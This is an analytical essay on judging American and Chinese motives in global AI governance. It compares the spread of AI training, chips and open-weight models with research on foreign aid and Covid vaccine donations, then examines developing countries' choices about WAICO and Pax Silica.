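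Climate talks are a useful precedent. China suspended them in August 2022 to punish the United States for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The suspension showed that China believed the Americans valued the talks and was willing to take them away. It was poor evidence about whether Chinese leaders wanted cleaner energy, because China went on building solar and wind power at home faster than any other country.

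Linkage reveals more when the concession demanded is out of proportion to the danger. A government that truly expected a catastrophe without an alert system would not give up the system over a shipment of chips. One that thought the danger small might sincerely do so, so outsiders learn more about how worried a government is than about whether it is honest. Likewise, by refusing to negotiate over chip controls, US officials showed that they value those controls more than whatever safety measures they think China would offer in return.

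MacCarthy and Schonander would rather keep the subjects apart. They want each country to share what it has learned and act for its own reasons, without exchanging concessions. This protects the talks from trade disputes and makes motives easier to judge, since neither side is acting to get something from the other. But it also means that each will do only what it already wanted to do. That may be enough for an alert channel. If the two governments ever try to agree on real limits to AI development, China will almost certainly ask about chips, and it would have good reason to ask even if its fear of AI were entirely sincere.

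## What the distribution of access reveals

The US and Chinese governments can keep most of their AI talks secret, but they can't as easily hide whom they help, because training courses, data centres and chip shipments all go to particular countries. A government that promises access to everyone still has to decide who gets it first and on what terms. Economists have judged foreign aid donors by such decisions for decades, checking whether the money goes to the countries that need it most or to those most useful to the donor.

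### Lessons from foreign aid

*Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (Alesina and Dollar, 2000) compared the aid that rich countries gave between 1970 and 1994 with the recipients' income, policies, colonial history and UN votes. Poorer countries received more aid. But a country one standard deviation more democratic than average received about 39% more, while one with a colonial past one standard deviation longer than average received about 87% more. Nordic governments paid most attention to poverty and good government, France favoured its former colonies, and the United States gave Egypt and Israel far more than their poverty could explain.

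Alesina and Dollar wrote in an earlier working paper that politics and strategy directed aid "much more than" need did. In the published article, they claimed only that politics and strategy mattered as much as need.

Chinese aid shows a similar mixture. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher et al., 2018) studied Chinese state finance to Africa from 2000 to 2013, separating aid in the strict sense, such as grants and very cheap loans, from loans on nearly commercial terms. Strict aid went more to poor countries, but also to countries that sided with China at the UN. Countries that voted with China an extra 10% of the time received about 86% more aid. The commercial loans followed business interests, so counting them as aid makes Chinese aid look more commercial than it is.

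In a 2019 article, *African Leaders and the Geography of China's Foreign Assistance*, Dreher and colleagues mapped 1,650 Chinese projects. They found that an African leader's home region received much more Chinese money while that leader was in office, but found no such bias in World Bank projects. A likely reason is that China lets recipient governments influence where the projects go, so part of the pattern reflects the motives of African presidents rather than Chinese officials. The same could happen with AI training if ministers choose who attends.

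### Who received Chinese vaccines

Covid vaccines are a closer comparison with AI than roads or dams are. A few countries made the vaccines, most countries wanted them, and China both sold and donated them.

*The political economy of vaccine distribution and China's Belt and Road Initiative* (Vadlamannati and Jung, 2023) examined 108 countries that had joined the Belt and Road. It found that Chinese investment in a country's Belt and Road projects from 2013 to 2019 predicted whether the country received Chinese vaccines in 2020 and 2021. An increase of one standard deviation in investment raised a country's chances of receiving them by 58%. Investment also predicted how many free doses a country got.

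But investment predicted fairly poorly which countries received Chinese vaccines. Given one country that received them and one that didn't, a model using only investment would identify the recipient about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding income, Covid deaths, trade and several other factors raised this to 66%. Deaths and income were strong predictors, which Vadlamannati and Jung accept as a sign of altruism. Latin American countries made about half the purchases, while most donations went to sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, the two poorest regions.

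Zhu's *Give but also take* examines the 114 million vaccine doses that China had donated to 92 countries by March 2022. China gave more to governments that voted with it at the UN and to those that bought more of its vaccines. Buyers received about 20,000 extra free doses for every million they bought, which Zhu compared to a 2% rebate. Countries with more recorded cases did not receive more.

The two studies disagree about need partly because they measured it differently. Vadlamannati and Jung used deaths up to August 2020, and Zhu used recorded cases at the end of that year. A poor country with few tests records few cases, even if many people are ill. Zhu also points out that Myanmar received 532 times as many doses as Guyana, although Guyana had over three times as many cases per million people. Total doses exaggerate the gap, because Myanmar has nearly 70 times as many people. It received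 about eight times as many doses per person.

The United States also had mixed motives for donating vaccines. Poorer countries received more doses per person, but so did countries with a large American military presence.

### A regression for AI access

A researcher could adapt these methods to AI by estimating an equation across all the countries that a donor might help:

access = *a* + *b* × need + *c* × donor interest + *d* × ability to use it + error

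"Access" could be measured as training places or computing power per million people. "Need" is how badly a country lacks computing power and trained people. "Donor interest" is what the donor could gain from the country, such as UN votes, minerals, customers or military bases. "Ability to use it" includes reliable electricity and technicians. The constant *a* is the starting level of access, and the error is the part of access that the other terms don't explain.

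As in the equation for WAICO's members, each number is the effect of one factor when the others stay the same. Here *b* is the extra access a country gets for each point of need, and *c* is the extra access for each point of donor interest. The donor seems to allocate access by need if *b* is clearly positive and *c* is close to zero, and by its own interest if *c* is large and *b* is close to zero. In aid research, both are usually positive.

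Suppose a researcher scores each factor from 0 to 10 and finds that *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 1.2 and *d* = 0.3. A country with great need (8), little to offer the donor (2) and poor electricity (3) would get 1 + 4 + 2.4 + 0.9 = 8.3 training places per million people. A country with less need (3), a lot to offer (8) and better electricity (6) would get 1 + 1.5 + 9.6 + 1.8 = 13.9. This donor responds to need but still gives more places per person to the country that needs them less.

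Leaving out the last factor would be unfair to donors that avoid the neediest countries only because of poor electricity.

Even a well-estimated equation can give the wrong idea of a donor's motive. A strategic donor may have a positive *b* because a poor government's support costs less to buy, and a sincere donor may have a positive *c* because friendly governments answer its letters and let its engineers in. A donor seeking prestige worldwide might spread its help evenly, which would make *c* close to zero.

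### China's training places and centres

At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 opportunities for AI training and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). That averages 1,000 places a year, about seven or eight for each of the Group of 77's 134 members. Eight trained people could help a small regulator significantly, but they could not run AI for a national health service. Some of the places may also be in seminars that last only a few days.

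At this size, a lot depends on how China divides the training places. If it reserved them all for the 37 countries that have joined it in WAICO, each would get about 27 a year. That would be a lot of training for Dominica, which has roughly 70,000 people. Reserving the places for members would also suggest that China was rewarding membership, unless the members were the countries that needed training most.

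China also plans AI cooperation centres with the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean community CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. Basu describes two existing centres, one for BRICS in Shanghai and one with Laos, which are meant to help build AI infrastructure and train people.

The six groups include most developing countries, so the offer isn't formally limited to China's friends. But membership doesn't match need. Egypt belongs to three of the groups, while the small Pacific island states belong to none. Paraguay and Eswatini would be useful test cases, because each belongs to one of the groups but recognises Taiwan's government instead of Beijing's. China has already left Eswatini out of the tariff-free trade it offers the rest of Africa. If Eswatini's engineers got places at the African centre, that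 would count against the view that China uses access to reward loyalty.

Xi also promised to help 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Xinhua did not name the countries. Once China does, anyone can compare them with the countries that suffer most from bad weather and have the weakest forecasts. Need for weather warnings is unusually easy to measure because there are records of storms, floods and the deaths they cause.

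### What earlier pledges delivered

China's record on Covid aid suggests that it often delivers something close to what it promised, but that its promises need careful reading. AidData, an American research group that tracks Chinese finance, found in *Mapping China's COVID-19 aid footprint* that China exceeded its pledge of $2 billion in aid. AidData could not determine whether China kept its pledge to "provide" 2 billion vaccine doses, because China hadn't made clear how many it meant to give and how many to sell. According to Vadlamannati and Jung, China had supplied more than 2 billion doses by September 2022, of which it sold 1.91 billion and donated 284 million, or about 13%.

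The United States promised to donate 1.1 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses and had shipped about 672 million, or 61% of that number, by the end of 2022. Despite this shortfall, it donated more than twice as many doses as China.

The two countries also donated through different channels. The United States sent most of its donations through COVAX, an international scheme that allocated vaccines by an agreed formula. China sent only about 3% of its donations that way and gave the rest directly, often at ceremonies where its ambassador stood beside local ministers. A government that gives through a common pool gives up much of the credit and the power to choose who benefits, so American use of COVAX is some evidence of a humanitarian motive. The AI equivalent would be a large contribution to a UN fund, like the $3 billion one Guterres has proposed.

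The record on AI training is short. In September 2024 China promised ten AI training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. It held workshops in Shanghai and Beijing, but outsiders can't easily tell how many people from each country attended the whole series, let alone whether they used what they learned. The phrase "5,000 opportunities" is as open to interpretation as "2 billion doses" was.

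### Equipment from the Digital Silk Road

Equipment gives a country more lasting access than a seminar does. Through the Digital Silk Road, the technology branch of the Belt and Road, Chinese companies have supplied mobile networks, facial recognition and other systems to Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. Basu notes that their offers are often cheaper and faster to deploy than Western ones, and that companies such as Huawei now supply critical parts of several developing countries' AI systems.

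Most of this access comes through ordinary business. Huawei would presumably sell a network to any government that could pay, so a sale reveals little about what Chinese leaders want. Subsidies are better evidence of motive, since easy loans from state banks would suggest strategy if they went mainly to countries with ports or minerals, rather than to those with poor networks, where need would be the likelier explanation.

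Equipment suppliers also keep some influence after the sale, because the buyer still needs spare parts and software updates. Basu argues that China uses this position to shape technical standards and mentions allegations that Chinese equipment contains back doors for spying. American equipment carries a similar risk, though fewer American officials mention it.

### Why Chinese companies give models away

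The regression can't test China's most valuable contribution to access, its open-weight models. Anyone can download them, whether or not their government votes with China, so *c* is zero by design. Differences in how much countries use these models come from the users.

Users still need hardware to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so it takes ten chips just to store the model. At roughly $30,000 each, they cost about $300,000. A ministry in a poor country could afford that, but a village clinic would have to rent the model or use a smaller one.

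The Chinese government presents openness as a public good. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi praised open source in Shanghai and said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Poor countries benefit from this openness whatever the motive. A university in Nairobi, for example, can adapt Kimi K3 to Swahili without asking permission.

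Market share is another explanation. Chatham House cites nearly one billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. Developers who build their products around Qwen may later pay Alibaba for computing power or support. The figure exaggerates Qwen's reach because automated systems download the same model repeatedly, but the audience is clearly large.

A shortage of chips may also push companies to release their models openly. A company that can't buy enough chips to serve foreign customers can let those customers run the model on their own machines. If this were the main reason, Chinese companies should become less open as their chip supply improves.

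But American companies have released open models without any such shortage. Meta did so for years, and Nvidia, which sells the chips people need to run them, has released its Nemotron models. Companies that are behind, or that earn their money elsewhere, often find it sensible to give models away because doing so builds their reputation, brings free improvements from outside engineers, and makes hiring easier.

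Chinese companies therefore have enough reasons of their own to publish their models, and the government didn't have to give up anything to let them. It has mostly taken credit for the companies' business strategy. Past releases are thus weak evidence that Chinese leaders want to share AI, although a government that disliked sharing could have stopped them.

### Would China limit downloads?

China's sharing of its AI models begins to test the government's motives only when officials see a reason to stop, which seems to have happened in 2026. Chinese agencies and leading AI companies discussed whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that the government wanted to protect national security and keep control of the most advanced technology, and that American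 models such as Mythos had increased its concern.

China's Commerce Ministry led discussions about limiting global access to Chinese AI models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), which summarises reporting by Reuters. The limits could cover closed models as well as open ones, but they might apply only to future models or never take effect. Officials were also considering whether to make the theft or leaking of AI technology a national security offence, and who should be allowed to invest in Chinese AI start-ups.

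No such limit appears to have taken effect by early December 2026, though China has not promised to keep downloads unrestricted. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights shortly before the Shanghai conference opened on 17 July, but it was not among the companies named in the reports of a possible limit, and K3 may have come too early for any new rule. At the conference, Xi urged governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, nine days after those reports said Chinese officials were considering using it to keep models in China.

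Whether China keeps allowing downloads of its best models is a stronger test of its motives than any speech, because those models are now close enough to the American ones that rivals could learn from them and foreigners could use them to attack Chinese computers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of governments that sincerely wanted to share AI would still allow downloads at this point, but only 20% of those that shared it just to win customers and influence would. An analyst who was 50% confident of China's sincerity should become 75% confident if downloads continue and 33% confident if they stop.

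The second conclusion needs care, because a sincere fear of misuse is also a reason to stop downloads. China's public support for safety would then conflict with its public support for access, and giving up access could be a sign that it meant what it said about safety.

The form of a restriction would help distinguish these motives. A government worried about misuse would restrict models that failed tests for dangerous abilities, and would restrict them for Chinese users too, since people in China could also misuse them. It might still let foreign hospitals and schools use a supervised version online. A government protecting its lead would restrict the best models only for foreigners, whether or not the models were dangerous. The reported plan looks more like an effort to protect a lead, because it concerned overseas access and included closed models, whose makers can already filter and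 monitor their use. But the reports are short, and a final rule could look quite different.

### The American offer

The US government mostly offers access for sale. In July 2025, it published an AI plan that promised to export complete AI packages, and Trump signed an order the same day creating a programme to do so. Groups of companies propose a package, including security measures, and name the countries they want to sell it to. The Commerce Department then selects which proposals can get public loans and guarantees.

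Companies will naturally propose countries that can pay. The programme may still help poorer countries if cheap loans let them afford it, so it is fairer to judge the programme by where the public money goes than by its sales.

Chip export rules affect access more than the programme does. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, none of them in the Group of 77, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and about twenty others could buy practically none. Most of the world, including India, Brazil and Poland, faced a limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, with ways to raise it. The limit would have hurt countries with serious plans to build data centres, but not the poorest countries, which couldn't have afforded the roughly $1.5 billion that 50,000 chips would cost.

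Trump's Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and has since dealt with many countries one at a time. The largest early deals were with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for a leading company in each country. The Emirates had promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those they would build at home. In the regression's terms, access went to countries with plenty of electricity and a lot to offer the United States, but no unusual need.

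The best American models raise a separate problem, because their makers keep the weights and provide the models as a service. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) reports that G7 leaders meeting in France in June 2026 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. The same day, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join the organisation that became WAICO. The contrast suited China, though "trusted" could mean that a country protects its computers well or that it sides with Washington.

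The US government also restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted those restrictions on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). That cleared the models for wider use, but in July the government still limited the most capable version to approved American users.

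### Security, a lead or a market

The security case for such conditions is strong. A criminal with a model like Mythos could break into a hospital's computers. Smugglers have moved restricted chips to China through third countries. Thieves could copy a model from a poorly secured data centre even if no company would have sold it to them. A government that sincerely worried about these risks would limit access even for countries it wanted to help.

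Chip restrictions also cost American companies sales, and Nvidia campaigned hard against the January 2025 rule, so a desire for markets can't explain the restrictions. Preserving the American lead could explain them, because fewer chips abroad mean fewer foreign competitors. The restrictions alone therefore don't show whether officials were motivated by safety or by staying ahead.

Terms unrelated to security reveal more about a government's motives than security terms do. A seller can reasonably ask a buyer to guard its data centre and report where its chips are. But an Emirati investment in American data centres does not improve security, and neither does a requirement to buy the applications along with the chips. When the White House offers its package to countries that join "America's AI alliance", it is at least partly asking for loyalty.

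The temporary limits on Anthropic's models fit the security explanation better. The government imposed the limits on a model with an obvious danger, reviewed the model and then relaxed the limits. A government that only wanted to preserve a lead would have had little reason to give foreigners access at the end of June. It might have yielded to a company that wanted to sell, but then we would expect the most capable version to have become available abroad as well.

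A published standard would settle more of the argument. If the US government specified the security a country needed to buy chips and use models, a qualified country with close ties to China could apply, and everyone could see the decision. The government could reply, sometimes correctly, that Chinese equipment in a country's network is a security risk. But it would have to explain why the same risk matters more in some countries than in others.

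### How the offers compare

| | Chinese offer | American offer |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free downloads; online use much cheaper than leading American models; equipment often cheaper | Mostly commercial prices, with public loans for some packages |
| Conditions | None on downloads so far; possible political conditions on training and equipment | Export licences and security terms, and sometimes investment or alignment |
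| Dependence | Low for a downloaded model, high for networks and data centres | High for chips, and higher for models that the supplier can switch off |
| Safety support | Weather warnings and some training; little sign of help with testing models | Safeguards run by the model's maker; security measures in export packages |

China's offer looks more generous than America's mainly because countries can download its models. A country that has saved a copy of Kimi K3 can keep using it even if China later bans exports, whereas it could lose access to an American model overnight. But the copy will slowly become outdated, and the country will depend on China's decisions if it wants the next model. The rest of China's offer creates much the same dependence as America's.

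Both sides provide little support for safety, which is especially odd for China, since its leaders present safety and access as one cause. A government that sincerely believed this would help recipients check what they received. It could train people to test models, pay for tests in languages such as Hausa or Khmer, and warn users when someone found a serious fault. Safeguards often work less well in languages that are rare in the training data, so this help would be most valuable to the countries that China says it wants to serve. The 5,000 places may yet include some of this help.

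Users of closed American models get more protection because the companies watch for misuse and can fix faults centrally. That protection comes with the product, so it is hardly evidence that the US government cares about foreigners. It also leaves decisions about a Kenyan user's safety with a company in California.

### The missing study

No study appears to have tested whether AI access follows recipients' needs or providers' interests, as studies of aid have done. The offers are new, and neither government publishes the figures in a usable form. An analyst's starting estimate should therefore come from the evidence on vaccines and older aid, and it is that both powers are probably responding to recipients' needs as well as their own interests. That evidence can't show how much each motive matters for AI.

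A researcher would need to know how many people from each country China trained, for how long and in what. They would also need contract prices and loan terms for equipment and, for American access, the chips licensed, shipped and refused for each country. Refusals and failed applications matter because a country that never asked for help is different from one that a donor turned down. At least rough measures of need already exist for electricity, internet use, computing power and technical education. UN voting records and trade figures from before the offers began also exist.

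AidData has shown that outsiders can assemble much of this information without a donor's cooperation, by combining news reports, official announcements and documents from recipient governments. Ministries often announce who has gone to Shanghai for training, and embassies often photograph them. If China keeps to an even schedule, about 1,000 people will have taken part by July 2027. Their nationalities alone would be enough to attempt a first estimate of *b* and *c*.

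## What developing countries' own choices reveal

Like other governments, those of developing countries want investment, votes and standing, and they decide which training courses, chips and memberships to accept. Their decisions are a fairly good guide to what an offer is worth, but not to why a richer country made it.

### What accepting an offer shows

A government that accepts an offer prefers it to the alternatives, which may be bad. A health ministry with only one possible supplier might accept an expensive system on poor terms. A ministry might also accept a cheap system from a donor whose motives it considers entirely cynical.

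Acceptance is still weak evidence of a donor's good intentions, because recipients see contract terms that outsiders don't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of governments would accept computing power from a donor that only wanted to help, and 60% would accept it from a donor that attached hidden political conditions. An observer who was 50% confident of the donor's good intentions should become about 54% confident after an acceptance, or about 43% confident after a refusal.

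The people who accept a system are often not the ones who have to live with it, either. For example, a president may welcome a facial recognition network that journalists in the capital fear.

### African governments on development and safety

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines two collections of African texts. One contains 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union. The other contains AI strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the African Union. Iluobe and Selvan graded the documents by hand because the speeches were too few and too varied for software to sort reliably.

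They graded each strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, and attention to safety, and on how precisely it described institutions and monitoring. They sorted the governments' speeches into three groups: those of "development champions", who mostly talk about growth; "governance advocates", who stress ethics and regulation; and "strategic balancers", who do both.

All thirteen national strategies scored high on development. On safety, Nigeria and Morocco scored high, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda medium-high, South Africa medium, and the other six low. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to what they call structural risks, such as the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced AI that pursues its own goals.

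The safety grades do not cover how much weight governments gave to sovereignty. The closest topic they cover is dependence on foreign technology, and Kenya's strategy does warn of "data colonialism" and the power of platforms. The African Union also uses the term "structural risk" differently. Its strategy applies the term to unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access to AI, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). The strategy has separate categories for environmental damage and for threats to African values. So African governments may worry about AI more than the safety grades suggest, but about different things.

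Nine countries appear in both collections, so their strategies can be roughly compared with their speeches. The strategies scored higher on safety than the speeches in Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia, and lower only in South Africa. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Officials may have written the safety chapters to please foreign donors and advisers. But a strategy also has room to cover more topics than a speech, and another reader might have graded some of these texts differently.

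Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often contain more ambition than a government can carry out. They used only statements in which AI was the main subject, and excluded some of these because of translation problems. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample consists of the most engaged governments. It also covers only what governments say about AI, not what they do.

African governments mostly stress the benefits of AI, though a cynic would expect countries that are behind to exaggerate its dangers in order to slow the leaders down. On regulation, many of them sound closer to the US than to the EU, even though they want the UN involved. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, expressed a similar view in Shanghai, saying that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

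One explanation is that AI safety seems like a luxury to a government whose schools lack electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the answer, because disinformation and the misuse of surveillance already harm Africans, and large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

### What the Group of 77 wants

The Group of 77's shared demands for technology transfer and finance are broad, so individual members' speeches are a better guide to what each government wants. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reported several speeches from the General Assembly in September 2026.

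Nearly all of these countries called for inclusion, and most also asked for something more tangible. Cameroon linked access to technology with reform of the international financial system, which is also a request for money. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, said that developing countries must be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", which would presumably bring them more of the industry's profits. Laos wanted AI to build local technical capacity. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, came closest to asking for a say in the rules when he warned that developing countries could come to depend on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere".

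Okolo and Raji openly call both for redistributing resources to what they call the Global Majority and for letting its governments participate meaningfully in making rules. They argue that AI systems trained mostly on Western data often work badly elsewhere, and that rich countries wrote many of the leading AI principles without involving most of the world. Their category apparently includes China, which by their own figures holds about 70% of AI patents, so any redistribution would need to distinguish China from countries such as Chad.

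A government can ask for money and still be sincere, because a country without data centres can need both the equipment and a say in decisions about AI. Hasan also complained about the water, energy and land that data centres use, which Malaysians would have reason to worry about even if raising the matter brought their country no commercial gain.

None of these speakers asked for a veto over what American or Chinese companies build. The group's preference for the UN is more ambiguous. A government might prefer the UN because every country has a seat there, or because the group's 134 members make up more than two thirds of the UN and could pass any General Assembly resolution if they all agreed. If the group demanded that a new AI body with real powers decide only by consensus, that would amount to asking for a veto.

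Other governments could test the demand for inclusion by making two separate offers: a seat on a body that sets testing standards, with no money attached, and free computing power. A government that accepts only the computing power probably cares mostly about resources, though a small ministry might turn down the seat because it has nobody to send.

### Why the Global South rarely acts as one

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, explain why developing countries want such different things. They judge each country's capability by its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and regulators. They then use its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships to work out its priorities. This gives four types:

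- Development-first: most African Union members, which want AI for farming, schools, health and public services.
- Rule-balancing: the ASEAN countries, which prefer flexible, non-binding rules.
- Sovereignty-shaping: India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want their own computing power and influence over international rules.
- External-embedding: Pacific and Caribbean states, which mostly adopt rules written by others.

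Cai and Guan cite a count of about 260 data centres in Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States. The stronger developing countries care about competitiveness and technical standards, while the weaker ones need infrastructure and finance. Cai and Guan therefore doubt that the Global South will soon become a "third pole" in AI governance. They expect looser coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages.

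Stronger states can also combine foreign offers, for example by borrowing data protection rules from the EU and industrial policy from China while working with American companies. Weaker states are more likely to copy one foreign model whole. So when Brazil accepts a Chinese offer, that is decent evidence that the offer is good, because Brazil had alternatives. If a small island state accepts the same offer, it might only show that the state had no other offers.

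In this report, Cai and Guan write that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is not difficult, and that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models and regulate purchases. They also recommend contracts that let buyers change suppliers, which would restrict Chinese companies as much as American ones. A Chinese university published the report at the Shanghai conference in the month WAICO was founded, when one might have expected it to promote China's offer.

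### Why India stayed out of WAICO

India looks like a natural member of WAICO. It champions wider access to AI. In September 2026, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York and warned them about new AI divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Brazil, Russia and South Africa, India's long-standing BRICS partners, all signed WAICO's founding agreement.

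One explanation is rivalry with China. An Indian commentator suggested in The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) that security concerns may have kept India out, at the risk of isolating it. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on the countries' disputed border in 2020, and India then banned dozens of Chinese apps. India also rejects China's Belt and Road, part of which crosses land that Pakistan holds and India claims. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO.

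However, India does work with China in some settings. It was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed and hosts, though that was before the border clash. In September 2026, India hosted the summit where BRICS leaders, including China's, adopted a joint declaration that recognised AI's "immense opportunities", as Zhang (2026) reported in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*. Rivalry explains why India would not join a new body under Chinese leadership, but it has not stopped India from working with China on more equal terms.

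India's ties with the United States are another possible reason. During its AI summit in February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for AI. It also signed a joint statement on an India-US AI partnership, according to Joseph's *India joins Pax Silica Initiative at India AI Impact Summit 2026*.

The American partnership may have made it harder for India to join China's proposed AI organisation later, but it can't explain why Indian officials were reluctant before the partnership existed. Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) noted that the State Department had launched Pax Silica only in December 2025. In August 2025, unnamed Indian officials were already prepared to welcome China's organisation in a joint declaration without joining it, according to Outlook Business' *India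 Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. India's relations with Washington were also poor that month, because Trump was raising tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%.

The same officials pointed to India's coming summit as part of its effort to shape global standards, and one said India could press for international norms without being a member. This is the best evidence that India wanted to lead rather than follow. India also benefited from hosting the summit, which was the first of its series in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that it ended with a "$200 billion boost". Renewable Matter (2026) interpreted the summit as a sign of India's ambition to present itself as an emerging technological power.

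In public, Indian ministers make more high-minded arguments. Nine days before WAICO's founding, junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh told the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva that such a dialogue belonged at the UN, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Jaishankar later defended every country's right to build its own models. Kapoor and Saad, two Indian analysts, think fear of technological dependence makes WAICO a dilemma for India.

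But India joined Pax Silica, which is outside the UN and led by the United States, whose companies design the chips India needs. Neither principle explains why India accepted the American invitation and declined the Chinese one, although a supply-chain agreement is different from an organisation that might write global rules. India probably declined mainly because of its rivalry with China and its wish to lead, with its American ties later becoming another reason to stay out.

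None of this shows that India's support for wider access is insincere. A better test of its sincerity would be what India gives to poorer countries that can do little for it in return. It already offers them its digital identity and payment software, which helps them but also raises India's standing.

### Countries that deal with both sides

In August 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters story. Kazakhstan is a potential source of critical minerals, so it has more to bargain with than most developing countries.

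Other governments belong to China's group while doing business with American companies. Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion in cloud and AI services in Indonesia and, in the same year, about $2.7 billion in Brazil. Two years later, both countries helped found WAICO. Neither government seems to think it must choose between a Chinese-led organisation and American data centres. They probably joined WAICO for what they might gain from it rather than to side with China, though they may also have wanted to please Beijing.

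This is consistent with Basu's finding in May 2026 that developing countries use some Chinese AI products without endorsing China's ideas about governance. Basu also found that they had not backed the new institutions China was proposing, but 38 countries have since signed the WAICO agreement. The first finding may still hold, since the agreement places few obligations on its members. Basu relies mainly on the past decade of cyber diplomacy, in which few countries fully accepted the Chinese and Russian vision of state control. India and Indonesia block online content, but Basu attributes such controls mostly to domestic politics rather than Chinese influence.

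Dealing with both sides may become harder. By mid-August 2026, the State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 partner governments that they could not also join China's AI framework, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pax Silica*. WAICO was still attracting new members at the time, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

While Kazakhstan could easily join both groups, its memberships were almost no evidence of which it valued more. If Washington enforces its condition, Kazakhstan's choice will show much more clearly what each offer is worth to it. The condition is also evidence of American motives. According to Reuters, the aim was to deny China the resources it needs for the most advanced AI, which it could use for military or economic dominance. That aim is partly about security, but it has little to do with what Kazakhstan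 needs.

### What surveys can add

No survey appears to have asked officials in developing countries to compare American and Chinese AI. The closest public evidence is a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. But most of the countries were rich, and people who don't trust a government to regulate AI can still use its companies' chatbots.

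Every year the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks Southeast Asian officials, academics and business people whether their region should side with China or the United States if it had to choose. In 2024 just over half chose China, and in 2025 just over half chose the United States. The question isn't about AI, but the close results suggest that an American demand to choose sides would divide the region.

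A better survey would describe the same AI system to two randomly chosen groups of officials, telling one group that it was American and the other that it was Chinese. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the supplier's nationality mattered, apart from price and quality.

### Does competition give developing countries a say?

In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) complains that the rest of the world has little say in how companies and governments build, test and govern AI. Iluobe and Selvan make a similar point about Africa, noting that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Chinese officials nevertheless tell developing countries that they need capacity-building, while American officials tell them that they need American technology and light regulation.

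WAICO at least gives its members formal seats, but Chatham House thinks China's strategy is to use the Global South's support to shape the rules itself. It will be easier to judge how much influence members have once they want something that China opposes. If they can amend or defeat a Chinese proposal, they have a real say.

A common reply is that rivalry between the great powers helps other countries, because each power has to improve its offer. Suppose a ministry would pay up to $10 million for an AI system that costs an American company $6 million to supply and a Chinese company $5 million. The American company can charge nearly $10 million if it is the only bidder, but if both bid, the Chinese company wins at just under $6 million and the ministry saves about $4 million. The ministry loses that saving if it has to join the American camp before it invites bids.

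The saving may not last. If switching suppliers would later cost the ministry $3 million, the Chinese company could charge almost $9 million when the contract is renewed. Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University in India, quoted in Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*, warns that indebted countries face "severe risks of algorithmic lock-in". He wants WAICO's members to insist on real technology transfer, open-weight models and control of their own data. Countries with large markets or scarce minerals have the best chance of getting these terms, while a small, poor country may attract only one bidder.

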